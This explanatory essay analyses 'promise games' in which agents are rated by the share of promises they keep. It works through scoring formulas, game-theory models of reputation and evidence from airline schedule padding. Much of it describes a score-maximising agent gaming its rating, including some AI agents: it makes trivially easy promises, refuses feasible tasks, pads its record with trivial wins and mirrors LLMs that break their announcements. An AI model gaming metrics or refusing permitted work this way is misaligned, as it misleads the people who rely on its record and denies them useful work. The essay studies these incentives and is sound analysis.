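# Agents that maximise their own reputation in a repeated promise game: incentives and gaming strategies

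## The promise game, the score and the agent that maximises it

A reputation system collects reports on how people, firms or programs have behaved and turns them into ratings that strangers can look up. Online marketplaces depend on such systems because buyers often have no practical way to enforce a contract. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out in *The Beta Reputation System* that the parties may not know which country's courts have jurisdiction, and that going to court can cost more than the contract is worth. A promise game is a simplified case of a reputation system. An agent (a person, a company or a piece of software) repeatedly states what it will deliver, then delivers it or fails to. Its history of kept and broken promises becomes its rating, which people use to decide whether to depend on it.

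An agent can raise its rating by performing better or by promising less, and most of what is interesting about promise games comes from the second option.

The name "promise game" has no single source. The stages of a round come from promise theory, a way of describing cooperation between independent agents that Mark Burgess introduced in 2004 and later developed with Jan Bergstra. The score comes from research on online marketplaces, and the reasoning about how agents respond to it comes largely from the economics of repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a closely similar setup, in which language models play six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately writes down what it intends to do and what it plans to announce. The models then make their announcements, see everyone else's, and choose their final actions.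 Comparing the stages shows whether a model that went against its announcement had planned to do so or had meant the announcement and then changed its plan.

### One round

A round of the promise game has six steps.

1. The agent sees its circumstances: what it is able to produce, how busy it is, what might go wrong.
2. The agent makes a promise, which is a statement, made before it acts, of what it will deliver. The statement sets an expectation in others.
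3. The promisee, the party for whom the promise matters, looks at the agent's score and decides whether to rely on the promise or go elsewhere.
4. The agent acts.
5. The assessor, whoever has the job of judging the outcome, compares it with the promise and records "kept" or "broken".
6. The assessor updates the score and publishes it, and the next round begins.

The promisee's freedom in step 3 is central to promise theory. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, calls it the Downstream Principle: the agent receiving an offer has the final say over what comes of it. Burgess concludes, rather severely, that a client whose supplier fails has only its own policy to blame, since it could have lined up a second supplier.

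Step 5 is much simpler than real life. In Bergstra and Burgess's *A static theory of promises* (2008), every agent that knows of a promise assesses it by its own preferred method, so two observers can disagree about the same outcome. Their *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) also allows a promise to end in four ways: the promiser keeps it, breaks it or withdraws it, or the promise goes out of date. The promise game has one assessor and two verdicts, which makes the arithmetic possible but gives the assessor a lot of discretion.

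### Two scores

The simplest score is the kept share, which is the number of promises kept divided by the number made. An agent that has kept 7 of its 8 promises has a kept share of 0.875.

*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2006) discusses this fraction as an estimate of how likely an agent is to keep its next promise, but objects that it leaves out the number of promises behind it. That number matters when combining two ratings. Suppose one source reports a kept share of 0.9 from 10 promises and another reports 0.5 from 100. Pooling the records gives 59 kept out of 110, or about 0.54. Someone who has only the two fractions can do little better than guess the weights, and a plain average would give 0.70.

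Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system supplies the usual repair. They treat each outcome as the toss of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Before any tosses, every bias from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. Each observed outcome then shifts the odds, and after *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones the expected bias is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2). In the language of promises:

smoothed score = (kept + 1) / (made + 2)

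The effect is the same as starting every agent off with one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one. Jøsang and Ismail work through the case of 7 good outcomes and 1 bad, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. They call 0.8 the most likely value, which is slightly off. It is the average of the distribution. The distribution peaks at 0.875, exactly the kept share, and the difference between the two numbers reflects how little anyone can conclude from eight observations. (For publication they stretch the scale to run from −1 to +1, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and a newcomer sits at zero. The stretching changes nothing of substance.)

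| Record | Kept share | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| No promises yet | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 kept of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 kept of 8 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 90 kept of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 50 kept of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

By kept share, an agent that has made one promise and kept it ranks above an agent that has kept 90 out of 100. The smoothed score reverses that order. It also rewards a longer record, so an agent that never fails must continue making promises for its score to approach 1.

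The newcomer's starting score of 0.50 is an assumption. Bergstra and Burgess note that an observer with no experience of an agent might start it at 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether the observer is trusting, neutral or untrusting. Their measure of standing in a community, which weights each agent's opinion of the others by that agent's standing, can give lower scores. In an example with eight agents and promises to pay bills, the five agents who had promised nothing received a trustworthiness of zero.

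The formula assumes that every toss uses the same coin. Jøsang and Ismail admit that marketplace feedback fits this model imperfectly, because a customer may be half satisfied, and they let *r* and *s* take fractional values to deal with it. Fractional values don't make the model fit a promise game, because the agent decides what to promise, and a promise to deliver within a month has a different chance of being kept than a promise to deliver tomorrow.

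### What the score is for

In a survey of reputation systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) write that the basic purpose is to help people decide whether to deal with someone in future. They regard the incentive for good behaviour as a natural side effect. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) similarly describes judging how reliable someone is before depending on them.

A score is informative if it should change an observer's estimate of how the agent will perform on the task at hand. The observer who matters is the next promisee, who wants to know whether the agent will meet a particular need. A score can be accurate about the past without being informative in this sense. For example, a courier might have kept all 200 of its promises to deliver within a month. Its smoothed score is accurate and above 0.99, but a customer who needs a parcel delivered by tomorrow morning learns very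 little from it.

Promise theory has terms for this gap. Bergstra and Burgess define trust as one agent's expectation, a probability between 0 and 1, that another agent will keep a promise. Each observer sets this value privately and separately for each kind of promise, so one can trust a firm to pay its bills without trusting it to deliver on time. Reputation results when an agent passes its valuation on to others. An agent with no experience of its own can then use someone else's valuation, but it also takes on any distortions introduced in the retelling, which Bergstra and Burgess compare to the spread of a rumour. A centrally published score removes the chain of retellings, but everyone then relies on one assessor's judgement.

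In promise theory, the content of a promise has a type, which is qualitative, and often a constraint, which is quantitative. "At least 10 units" and "at least 60 units" would naturally share a type and differ in their constraint. The community measure in the 2006 paper and the kept share both group together all promises of one type. Bergstra and Burgess even allow an observer with no direct evidence to use the agent's record on other types of promise, though they concede that it is easy to question whether this is rational. An individual observer who finds this grouping too crude can divide promises more finely, but a reader who sees only a single published number can't.

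The 2014 paper adds a distinction between credibility and trust. Credibility concerns whether an agent of this sort could keep the promise at all. A promise to swim the Atlantic unaided is not credible, whatever the character of the person who makes it. Trust concerns whether this particular agent will keep a promise that it could keep. An observer checks credibility first and may discard a promise that fails. This filters out promises that are too hard, but neither check filters out promises that are too easy, since an undemanding promise is credible and very likely to be judged "kept".

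People act on trust, so errors in it have practical consequences. Bergstra and Burgess trace a case in which a consultant promises a user that certain programs are adequate for certain tasks. The user's trust runs on a five-point scale from −2 to 2 and starts at 1. If the first program fails, trust drops to 0 and the user refuses to install the next one the consultant recommends. If a success comes before the failure, trust rises to 2 and then falls only to 1, so the user installs the next program, which works. An early failure can therefore deprive an agent of the chance to make up for it. Burgess adds that trust saves work, because customers check more often on suppliers that seem less trustworthy. A customer misled by a high score is likely to check less when checks are needed.

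### Two kinds of agent

What an agent does in this game depends on why it cares about its reputation. A payoff-maximiser values reputation only for the business or cooperation it brings, while a score-maximiser's goal is the score itself. A contractor whose bonus depends on the share of promises it keeps is close to a score-maximiser, as is a program trained with the score as its reward.

The familiar kind of agent maximises its payoff. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard account of its motive, which is that a reputation for keeping promises is useful when dealing with the same people repeatedly. But if reputation is only a means to future gains, a large enough gain today can justify sacrificing it. Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through fraud, and recount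 how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built partly through honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer grew suspicious just before paying.

A score-maximiser has no reason to do this. Suppose it has kept 7 promises out of 8. If it keeps the next one, its smoothed score rises to 9/11, about 0.82. If it breaks the next one, the score falls to 8/11, about 0.73. The money it could make by breaking the promise does not enter into the comparison at all. After 98 promises the difference between keeping and breaking shrinks to 1/101, or about 0.01, which a payoff-maximiser might gladly give up for a sufficiently profitable betrayal. To a score-maximiser it is still a pure loss. (It might break one promise in order to keep two others, but that is a matter of scheduling.)

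This makes the score-maximiser the safer partner in one respect, but it doesn't aim to make promises that are useful to the promisee. A payoff-maximiser that promises too little will lose customers and therefore payoff, whereas a score-maximiser has reason to avoid losing customers only if the loss affects its score.

Most published models concern payoff-maximisers. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) analyses a trust game by tracking the long-run player's continuation value, which is the value to that player of all future play. (The "promise keeping" condition in its proofs is a technical requirement that future play deliver the value assigned to the player, and is unrelated to whether anyone keeps their word.) *When Agents Lie* likewise gives each player a payoff from the actions chosen. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, alongside contracts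 and delegation, among the devices that help agents make commitments, so it also treats reputation as a means to something else. Such results explain much about when an agent will betray a partner, but they do not carry over directly to an agent that cares only about its reputation score.

People don't completely fit the description of either the score-maximiser or the payoff-maximiser. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tests two other motives, a preference for keeping one's word and a dislike of letting down other people's expectations. Both agents lack these motives by construction, so a prediction about either may be too pessimistic for people who have them.

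### Two sellers and a buyer

Suppose agent A produces between 0 and 100 units each round and agent B produces between 0 and 200, with every quantity in each agent's range equally likely. Effort does not affect how much they produce. Each agent promises "at least *x* units" and chooses its own *x*. When it makes the promise, it knows its own range but not how much it will produce that round.

For any *x* up to 100, agent A keeps a promise of *x* units with probability 1 − *x*/100 and agent B with probability 1 − *x*/200. A buyer who needs 60 units would get them from agent A 40% of the time and from agent B 70% of the time, so the buyer should prefer B by a wide margin.

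If both agents promised exactly 60 units every round, their kept shares would settle near 0.4 and 0.7, and the buyer could tell from the scores which agent was more likely to keep that promise. But each agent chooses its own *x*, and the buyer sees only the two published scores, not the agents' ranges or the promises behind their records. Neither score's definition prevents an agent from setting *x* very low.

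## Working out which promises the agent will make

Each seller in the example chooses only the number *x* in the promise "at least *x* units". Each unit added to *x* lowers the seller's chance of keeping the promise, which is 1 at *x* = 0. If both sellers want to maximise the share of promises they keep, they will promise at least 0 units in every round, keep every promise, and each score 1.0.

Neither seller has lied to the buyer who needs 60 units, but that buyer now sees two perfect records and might as well choose at random. That gives a 55% chance of getting the 60 units, whereas choosing B would have given 70%.

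Forbidding promises of zero barely helps. With a minimum of 1 unit, agent A's kept share settles near 0.99 and agent B's near 0.995. An observer would need roughly 2,400 rounds from each agent before a gap that small exceeded two standard errors. If both agents promised 60 units, about 20 rounds would be enough.

An easy promise is one set so low relative to what the agent can do that the agent is almost sure to keep it, such as "at least 1 unit". How easy a promise is depends on who makes it. Agent A breaks a promise of 10 units one time in ten, while agent B breaks it one time in twenty.

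### The acceptance rule

Agents can't always write their own promises. Often a client arrives with a task on fixed terms, which makes it an assigned promise, and the agent can only accept or refuse. Suppose the agent has kept *k* promises out of *n*, so that its smoothed score is *s* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and suppose it would keep the new promise with probability *p*. If it accepts, its expected score becomes (*k* + 1 + *p*) / (*n* + 3). Subtracting the old score from the new one leaves

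change in expected score = (*p* − *s*) / (*n* + 3)

Accepting raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *s*. In words, the agent should take on a task only if its chance of success is better than its current score. (The kept share obeys the same rule, with *n* + 1 at the bottom and the kept share in place of *s*.)

The agent's standard for accepting work therefore rises with its own success. For the two sellers, the rule gives these limits on the orders they will take:

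| Record so far | Smoothed score | A accepts orders below | B accepts orders below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises yet | 0.50 | 50 units | 100 units |
| 7 kept of 8 | 0.80 | 20 units | 40 units |
| 90 kept of 100 | 0.89 | about 11 units | about 22 units |
| 50 kept of 50 | 0.98 | about 2 units | about 4 units |

The buyer needs 60 units. Agent A has a 40% chance of delivering them and refuses from the start. Agent B has a 70% chance and a newcomer's score of 0.50, so it accepts. If B delivers, its score rises to 0.67 and it accepts a second order. If it delivers again, its score reaches 0.75 and it turns the buyer away. B is still as likely to deliver as before, but its score is now higher than its chance of delivering, so another promise would lower its score on average.

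The same arithmetic applies wherever someone publishes success rates without recording how hard each case was. A surgeon with a 98% success rate lowers it, on average, by operating on a patient with a 95% chance of success, even if no other surgeon could offer that patient better than 60%. A failure would be recorded as a broken promise, with no note of how difficult the case was. Researchers at Google DeepMind have warned of AI agents that accept only simple tasks.

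The rule as stated accounts only for the next promise's effect on the score. An agent that plans for its score at some later date should be more selective, because the order in which it keeps and breaks promises doesn't affect the final score. It should accept a task only if the chance of success is higher than the score it would otherwise finish with. Suppose a newcomer expects to make 50 promises and keep them all, finishing at 51/52, or 0.981. On its first day, someone offers it an extra task with a 90% chance of success. Its current score is 0.50, so the short-term rule would have it accept. But accepting would lower its expected final score to 51.9/53, or 0.979, so it refuses.

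All this assumes that the agent knows *p*. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) describe future labour markets in which AI agents choose their own jobs. They reasonably argue that an agent will usually judge its own ability more accurately than the market does, because it has private information as well as the public record. An agent will accept tasks that lower its score if it overrates itself, and refuse tasks that would have raised its score if it underrates itself.

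Their agents maximise payoff, though, and that changes which jobs they take. Such an agent may take a badly paid job to build its reputation or to learn something. It may also take a job that it expects to hurt its score if the fee is large enough, whereas a score-maximiser would refuse that job at any fee.

### Dilution

An agent with an imperfect record can raise its score by making easy promises. Suppose it has attempted 10 hard tasks and succeeded at 9. Its smoothed score is 10/12, or 0.833. If it then makes 90 trivial promises and keeps them all, it has kept 99 out of 100, and its score rises to 100/102, or 0.980. A reader who takes the score at face value will think the risk of failure has fallen from one in six to about one in fifty, even though the risk on a hard task hasn't changed.

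Dilution can also reverse a ranking. An agent that succeeded at only 5 of the same 10 hard tasks starts at 0.50. After 90 trivial promises it reaches 96/102, or 0.941, well above the better agent if that agent hasn't padded its record. An agent can still reach a high score after any number of failures. One that has kept 9 of 10 promises needs 28 trivial promises to reach 0.95, and one with a worse history needs more.

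Padding also reduces the damage a later broken promise does to the score, as any long record does. After 9 kept promises out of 10, one more broken promise lowers the score from 0.833 to 0.769. After 99 out of 100, it lowers the score only from 0.980 to 0.971. Only a payoff-maximiser can take advantage of this, because the score-maximiser's threshold for accepting work has by then risen to 0.980.

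In some settings, the length of a good record is real evidence. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) analyses a long-run player who can misbehave and then easily erase the evidence. Observers can't count erased entries, so the player shows its honesty through the length of its record. A longer record gives the player more to lose. The smoothed score also rewards length, but an agent can lengthen its record with trivial promises, and a single failure lowers the score less as the record grows.

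### Keeping quiet, stopping early and doing no more than promised

An agent that makes no promises breaks none, so it keeps the score that observers give to a stranger. If that score is 0.50, making no promises is best only for an agent that can find no task with a better than even chance of success. If it is 1, as with the trusting observers that Bergstra and Burgess describe, no agent can raise its score by making promises.

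In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) build a model with this second kind of starting point. Pairs of players from a simulated population of 100 play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before playing, the two can make a joint commitment to cooperate if both are willing. If they do, everyone else then forms a good opinion of a player who cooperates and a bad opinion of one who defects. Opinions don't change when there is no commitment. Since everyone begins with a good reputation, a player who never commits keeps it.

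Krellner and Han made commitments joint partly to close this loophole. They argue that if observers judged a player for committing alone, the partner "could just avoid judgement forever by never committing", and anyone would then have little reason to commit.

In their simulations, staying silent mostly fails, because players copy strategies that earn more and a player who never commits misses out on cooperation. The simulations start with a population of silent defectors, who neither commit nor cooperate. Cooperating costs the cooperator 1, and making a commitment costs each party 1. When cooperation brings the partner a benefit of 5.5, the silent defectors almost disappear, and the most common strategy becomes committing only with partners of good reputation and then keeping the commitment. When the benefit is only 1.5, it doesn't cover the two costs, and silent strategies survive.

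Suppose players copied whoever had the best reputation instead of whoever earned the most. Observers in the model sometimes mistake cooperation for defection. At an error rate of 5%, a player who keeps every commitment has an average reputation of about 0.95, while a player who has never made one still has a reputation of 1. A population of score-maximisers would therefore learn not to make commitments, and the cooperation that Krellner and Han found would not begin.

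The kept share also gives an agent a reason to stop early, which is a variant of silence. An agent that has made one promise and kept it has a kept share of 1.0, which further promises could lower but not raise, so it should make no more. The smoothed score removes this incentive as long as the agent can find promises it is certain to keep, because each one moves the score a little closer to 1. If it can't find any, the acceptance rule still makes it stop once its score exceeds its chance of keeping each promise still on offer.

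The assessor records "kept" whether a seller who promised 10 units delivers 10 or 100, so if supplying extra units takes any money or effort, the seller stops at 10. The buyer loses out both because the promise was low and because the seller delivers no more than was promised.

A score-maximiser will also keep promises that are no longer useful. Suppose a caterer has promised lunch for 60 people at a conference, and the organisers cancel the conference the night before. Everyone would be better off if the caterer stayed at home, but the promise game scores every promise as either kept or broken, even if the parties have agreed to drop it. The caterer therefore delivers 60 lunches to an empty hall so that the promise is scored as kept. For the same reason, the agent won't switch to a better plan halfway through a job if the new plan departs from the wording of the promise.

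### A perfect record and no trust

A payoff-maximiser can also end up with a perfect record of keeping unambitious promises for a different reason. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that serves a long series of customers, once each. At the start of every round, the firm privately learns whether high quality is cheap or expensive to produce, then announces high or low quality. The firm then chooses what to produce, and at the same moment the customer chooses whether to trust it. Customers hear the current announcement, but their record of earlier rounds is almost the same as the one in the promise game, showing only whether the firm did what it had announced, not what it announced or produced.

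The firm is one of two types, and customers don't know which. An honest firm chooses its announcements to suit itself but always carries them out. An opportunistic firm can announce one thing and do another. The two types have the same payoffs:

| Firm produces | Customer | Firm's payoff, cheap day | Firm's payoff, expensive day | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | trusts | 1 | −1 | 2 |
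| High quality | does not trust | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Low quality | trusts | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Low quality | does not trust | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In any single round, the firm earns more by choosing low quality, whatever the customer does. A customer who thinks nothing restrains the firm will therefore stay away, and the firm will earn 0.

The firm would do better if customers believed what it said. On cheap days it could announce high quality, deliver it and earn 1. On expensive days it could announce low quality, lose the sale and earn 0. If half of all days are cheap, the firm would average 0.5. A reputation for always producing high quality would be worth less, since the firm would earn 1 on cheap days and lose 1 on expensive ones, for an average of 0. A reputation for honesty lets the firm adjust to circumstances, which is the main reason Fudenberg and colleagues give for studying such reputations.

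But honesty may earn the firm nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone. In this equilibrium, both types of firm announce and deliver low quality in every round, and no customer ever trusts either type. Each firm keeps every promise it makes, so its kept share is 1.0, but its payoff is always 0.

An honest firm that tries to break out of this equilibrium by announcing high quality on a cheap day ends up with −1 instead of 0. Customers assume that any firm promising high quality is opportunistic and will deliver low. The honest firm has to keep its promise, so it produces high quality for a customer who doesn't trust it. An opportunistic firm gains nothing from the announcement either, because nobody would believe it.

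The honest firm also can't build its reputation by taking such losses for a while. Customers already expect both types to keep their word in every round, so they learn nothing from another "kept" on the record, and their suspicion goes untested. The record also doesn't show that the promise was ambitious.

The equilibrium depends entirely on what customers believe about ambitious announcements. Nobody in the model values a high score for its own sake, and both types of firm would promise high quality on cheap days if customers believed them. A score-maximising seller that promises 0 units would still promise 0 however much its buyers trusted it. The two cases look identical on the record but need different remedies. Persuading buyers to give ambitious promises a chance would help the firm, but the seller will change only if the score changes.

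(A score-maximiser put in charge of this firm would actually be indifferent between the two announcements. The firm controls its own quality, so it can keep either promise with certainty. Easy promises have a strict advantage only where the agent might fail, as the two sellers might, or where keeping the harder promise takes effort that the agent would sooner avoid.)

Publishing the details would not necessarily solve the firm's problem. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it can be stuck with a low payoff even when later customers see every past announcement and action.

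### Why occasional constraints help

The bad equilibrium assumes that the firm can always choose either quality level, but in practice one may be unavailable. A contractor who falls ill can't do high-quality work that day, and a factory with an inspector on the premises can't risk low-quality work. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper covers cases where each possible action is occasionally the only one available and customers can't tell when. In these cases, a sufficiently patient firm of either type earns at least close to its full commitment payoff (0.5 in the example) in every equilibrium.

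In the product example, let the firm be restricted to high quality with probability ε, restricted to low quality with probability ε, and free to choose the rest of the time. If cheap days occur with probability *p*, a patient firm can count on at least

(1 − ε)*p* − 7ε(1 − *p*)

If promises are easy to keep on half of all days, the guarantee comes to 0.46 when ε is 1% and 0.30 when ε is 5%. It approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks, but at exactly zero it vanishes and the equilibrium with no trust is possible again.

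An honest firm can benefit from losing the option to produce low quality. It then has to announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as a sign of dishonesty. If opportunistic firms never announce high quality, any firm that does must be honest, and customers should believe it. If opportunistic firms announce high quality and then deliver low quality, they break promises that honest firms keep, so a kept promise is evidence that a firm is honest.

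A small invented calculation shows how quickly kept promises can build a reputation. Suppose customers give a firm a 10% chance of being honest, and think an opportunistic firm would break its word half the time. Each kept promise then doubles the odds that the firm is honest, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9. After four kept promises, the chance that the firm is honest is 64%, and customers who still expected betrayal would be ignoring the evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that the expected number of rounds in which customers disbelieve the firm has a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. The limit in their proof is higher when the restrictions are rarer, which is why the firm has to be patient.

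Real firms also make promises in good faith that they later find they can't keep. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric had promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but in 1992 losses at newly acquired foreign operations wiped out the surplus. The published version of the paper, *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), allows for this by modelling an honest firm that keeps its word whenever it can, but may discover after the announcement that it can't. The guarantee still holds if the firm usually knows in advance what it will be able to do and if every combination of available actions sometimes occurs. It also holds when the record contains some errors, such as those introduced by word of mouth. Because an honest firm can now lose reputation through bad luck, the number of rounds without trust no longer has a fixed limit. However, their share of the total, with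 later rounds counting for less, still shrinks towards zero as the firm's foresight improves.

The 2022 paper adds a warning about showing customers too much. If they can see the whole history of announcements and actions, an opportunistic firm that wants to pass for honest has to do more than keep its word. It must also announce the things that an honest firm would announce, and those may not be the things that pay it best. In the paper's example this leaves the opportunistic firm with 1.75 in one equilibrium, when it could have earned more than 1.8 by committing itself. Letting each customer see details from a limited number of past rounds does not cause the problem. (Reputation theory has since moved on to more general conditions for securing a commitment payoff, as in *Marginal Reputation* (2024).)

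Theorem 1 offers some encouragement to someone judging a score. It shows that a bare record of kept and broken promises can support trust in ambitious promises, provided that the agents want business and can wait for it. It does not show that customers learn which type of agent they are facing. The guarantee also covers opportunistic firms, which can secure it by keeping their word as an honest firm would. It does not extend to score-maximisers. A score-maximiser facing occasional restrictions announces whatever it is surest of being able to do, regardless of whether anyone buys.

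### When leaders lower expectations and when they raise them

Modest promises are safe, yet politicians, lawyers and managers sometimes make bold ones. *Managing expectations* (Lindstädt and Staton, 2011) tries to explain why people make both kinds. Many candidates promise victory, but John F. Kennedy, the paper's example, publicly predicted that he would win less than half the vote in the 1960 West Virginia primary when his private polling put him at about 60%.

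Lindstädt and Staton's model has a sender, who wants support, and a receiver, who might give it. The sender is of high or low quality and claims to be one or the other. The receiver then decides whether to pay for a trial performance, and after the trial either gives full support or falls back on a default option. A high-quality sender usually performs well in the trial and a low-quality sender never does. Besides the pay, the sender cares about how the trial compares with its claim. It is penalised for falling short of a high claim and gets a bonus for exceeding a low one. Lindstädt and Staton take both effects from research on voters, consumers and investors. A score with only two verdicts has no such bonus, so an agent that maximises its score has even less reason than their sender to exceed its claims.

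What senders claim depends heavily on how much effort a trial takes the receiver. When it takes little, the receiver will watch whatever the sender says about itself, so both types of sender claim low quality. They risk nothing by doing so, and the good ones may collect the bonus. This is the familiar advice to promise little and deliver more, and it suits a captive audience. Lindstädt and Staton cite the British prosecutors at General Pinochet's extradition hearing in 1999, who began by understating their evidence to a magistrate who was going to hear all of it regardless.

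When trials cost more, the receiver becomes choosy, and a sender who claims low quality may get no trial at all. What happens next depends on how much it hurts to fall short:

- If it hurts very little, and high-quality senders are fairly common, low-quality senders overpromise. They fail the trial but keep the trial fee. Since good senders sometimes fail as well, nobody can be sure that they were bad.
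- If it hurts a moderate amount, senders can tell the truth. Suppose that full support is worth 0.1 to the sender, that a high-quality sender passes the trial 80% of the time, and that the receiver would support a self-declared high-quality sender even after one poor trial. A low-quality sender who lies is certain to fall short, so it stays honest if falling short costs more than 0.1. A high-quality sender falls short only one time in five, so it can afford to speak up as long as the cost is below 0.5.
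- If it hurts a great deal, even good senders may claim to be poor ones, knowing that the receiver will ignore them. The receiver makes do with the default option, and the good sender gets nothing. Lindstädt and Staton call this defensive, to distinguish it from the cheerful underpromising of someone with a captive audience.

Harsher penalties are not a reliable remedy for broken promises, because past a certain point they stop the people whose promises are worth having from making them.

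All of this depends on the receiver being able to look elsewhere, which matters to a score-maximising agent only if its promises don't count towards its score until somebody relies on them. In that case, the agent will make the smallest promise that a receiver will still rely on. If promises count whether or not anyone relies on them, being ignored doesn't lower its score.

Lindstädt and Staton say that their predictions still need testing. Their model covers a single encounter, and they leave open how many times a person can get away with posing as worse than they are. A promisee who watched the same agent beat a string of modest promises would presumably realise it was posing, but one who knew only the share of promises the agent kept would not, because that share counts a barely met promise the same as one exceeded tenfold.

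## Checking the prediction against airlines, companies and freelancers

The two sellers are invented, but airlines, listed companies and freelancers are real agents with some say over the targets others score them on. None of them wants the score for its own sake. (Politicians also write their own targets, but with election pledges the harder problem is deciding which ones they kept.) If the reasoning so far is right, airlines, companies and freelancers should set lower targets once someone starts keeping score, and stop lowering them when that begins to cost them money.

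### Airlines write their own timetables

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has required large airlines to report their punctuality since 1987. It counts a flight as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes after the scheduled time. The airline chooses the scheduled time, so each timetable entry is a promise made by the agent that has to keep it. The published on-time rate is the share of these promises kept, with the 15-minute allowance.

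According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026), 76.14% of flights arrived on time in the first half of 2026. Southwest came fourth with 74.76% and American fifth with 74.38%. American scheduled just over a million flights, so about 3,900 more on-time arrivals would have put it ahead of Southwest. If, hypothetically, 1% of American's flights arrived exactly 15 minutes late, adding one minute to every scheduled flight time would have moved it past Southwest without getting any passenger there sooner.

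Before the score existed, DOT had the opposite complaint. *Transportation Dept. Raps Delta, Eastern Flight Scheduling*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that DOT suspected the two airlines of scheduling too many flights at Atlanta's peak hours, knowing that some would leave late. Convenient departure times sell tickets, and nobody was yet publishing how often the airlines met them.

The closest thing to an experiment comes from three airlines that joined the scheme later than the others. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, studied how timetables changed when these airlines had to start reporting. The newcomers lengthened their scheduled flight times by 1.4 minutes on average. Other airlines added about 2.3 minutes on routes where they competed with the newcomers. Actual flight times stayed the same, yet the on-time record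 of the airlines already reporting improved by 15%.

This is a mild form of the easy-promise strategy. Congestion is a poor explanation, because the flights took no longer than before. With only three newcomers, this could still be a coincidence, though it would have to affect their rivals on the same routes as well.

Two minutes can matter so much because the ranking counts a flight as late or on time using a single cutoff. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, point out that this gives airlines a reason to focus on flights close to the 15-minute mark. Cutting a delay from 16 minutes to 14 adds an on-time flight to an airline's record, while cutting one from three hours to two doesn't improve its ranking. They find that airlines differ in how they respond to this incentive.

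### How much padding is gaming?

Scheduled flight times have grown by much more than two minutes. Adding extra time to a timetable is called schedule padding. *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Yuan and Lederman, 2018) compared scheduled and actual flight times from 1990 to 2016, matching flights by airline, route and calendar month. The Upshot, the New York Times's data desk, looked at one route, from New York's JFK airport to Los Angeles. A Singapore Management University study, reported by The Jet Set, sampled busy non-stop routes and allowed for traffic growth and congestion at particular airports.

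| Comparison | Scheduled time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes and colleagues, 1990 to 2016 | about 8 minutes longer | longer, but by less |
| The Upshot, JFK to Los Angeles since 1995 | 23 minutes longer | 18 minutes longer |
| The Jet Set on the Singapore study, 1986 to 2016 | 6.2 to 9.8 minutes longer, after allowing for congestion | no figure |
| Forbes and colleagues, newly scored airlines | 1.4 minutes longer | unchanged |

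On the Los Angeles route, 18 of the 23 extra minutes in the schedule reflect a longer actual flight time. An airline that left out those 18 minutes would be making promises it expected to break, so only the other five are open to dispute. The Singapore estimate leaves more minutes in dispute, but it allows for congestion instead of comparing the schedule with the actual flight time, and flights can slow down for other reasons.

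The timing also doesn't fit gaming very well. If the public score were the main cause of padding, the largest increases should have come soon after 1987, but Forbes and colleagues find them after 2008. GAO's *Airlines' On-Time Performance*, an early review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that airlines had adjusted their scheduled times but found no clear trend towards better punctuality. Airlines may have been slow to learn, or early padding may only have kept pace with slower flights.

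Even the minutes beyond the actual increase aren't necessarily dishonest, because "how long will the flight take?" has several honest answers. Take an invented route on which every flight needs at least 120 minutes, plus some extra time that averages 20 minutes. Usually the extra time is short, but now and then it is very long (an exponential distribution). The airline might publish any of these:

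| What the timetable forecasts | Scheduled time | Share of flights on time |
|---|---|---|
| The time that half of flights beat | 134 minutes | 76% |
| The average time | 140 minutes | 83% |
| The time that nine flights in ten beat | 166 minutes | 95% |

The flights are identical in all three rows. A traveller with a connection to catch would probably like the third timetable best, and someone comparing journey times might prefer the first. (The resemblance between 76% and the industry's real record is an accident of the invented numbers.)

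The Upshot reports that flights on the Los Angeles route arrived after their scheduled time 51% of the time in 1995 and 37% after two decades of padding. On the invented route, if any arrival after the scheduled time counts as late, a flight scheduled at the halfway time is late 50% of the time and one scheduled at the average time is late 37% of the time. So the change could be only a move from one fair forecast to another. *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?* supports this reading of the early years. In its data on nearly 67 million flights between 1988 and 2000, airlines scheduled flights for well under their expected travel time. The paper attributes this to crew pay, which makes longer schedules expensive.

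Airlines also have practical reasons to pad. View from the Wing's *American Airlines Is Spending Millions To Add Minutes To Flights* argues that airlines pad as insurance, paying a small, predictable cost to avoid some of the missed connections, stranded crews and misplaced bags that follow when a tight schedule slips. On this account, most passengers never look up punctuality figures, so padding would do little to impress them. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why airlines should need more insurance just when they or their rivals enter the ranking.

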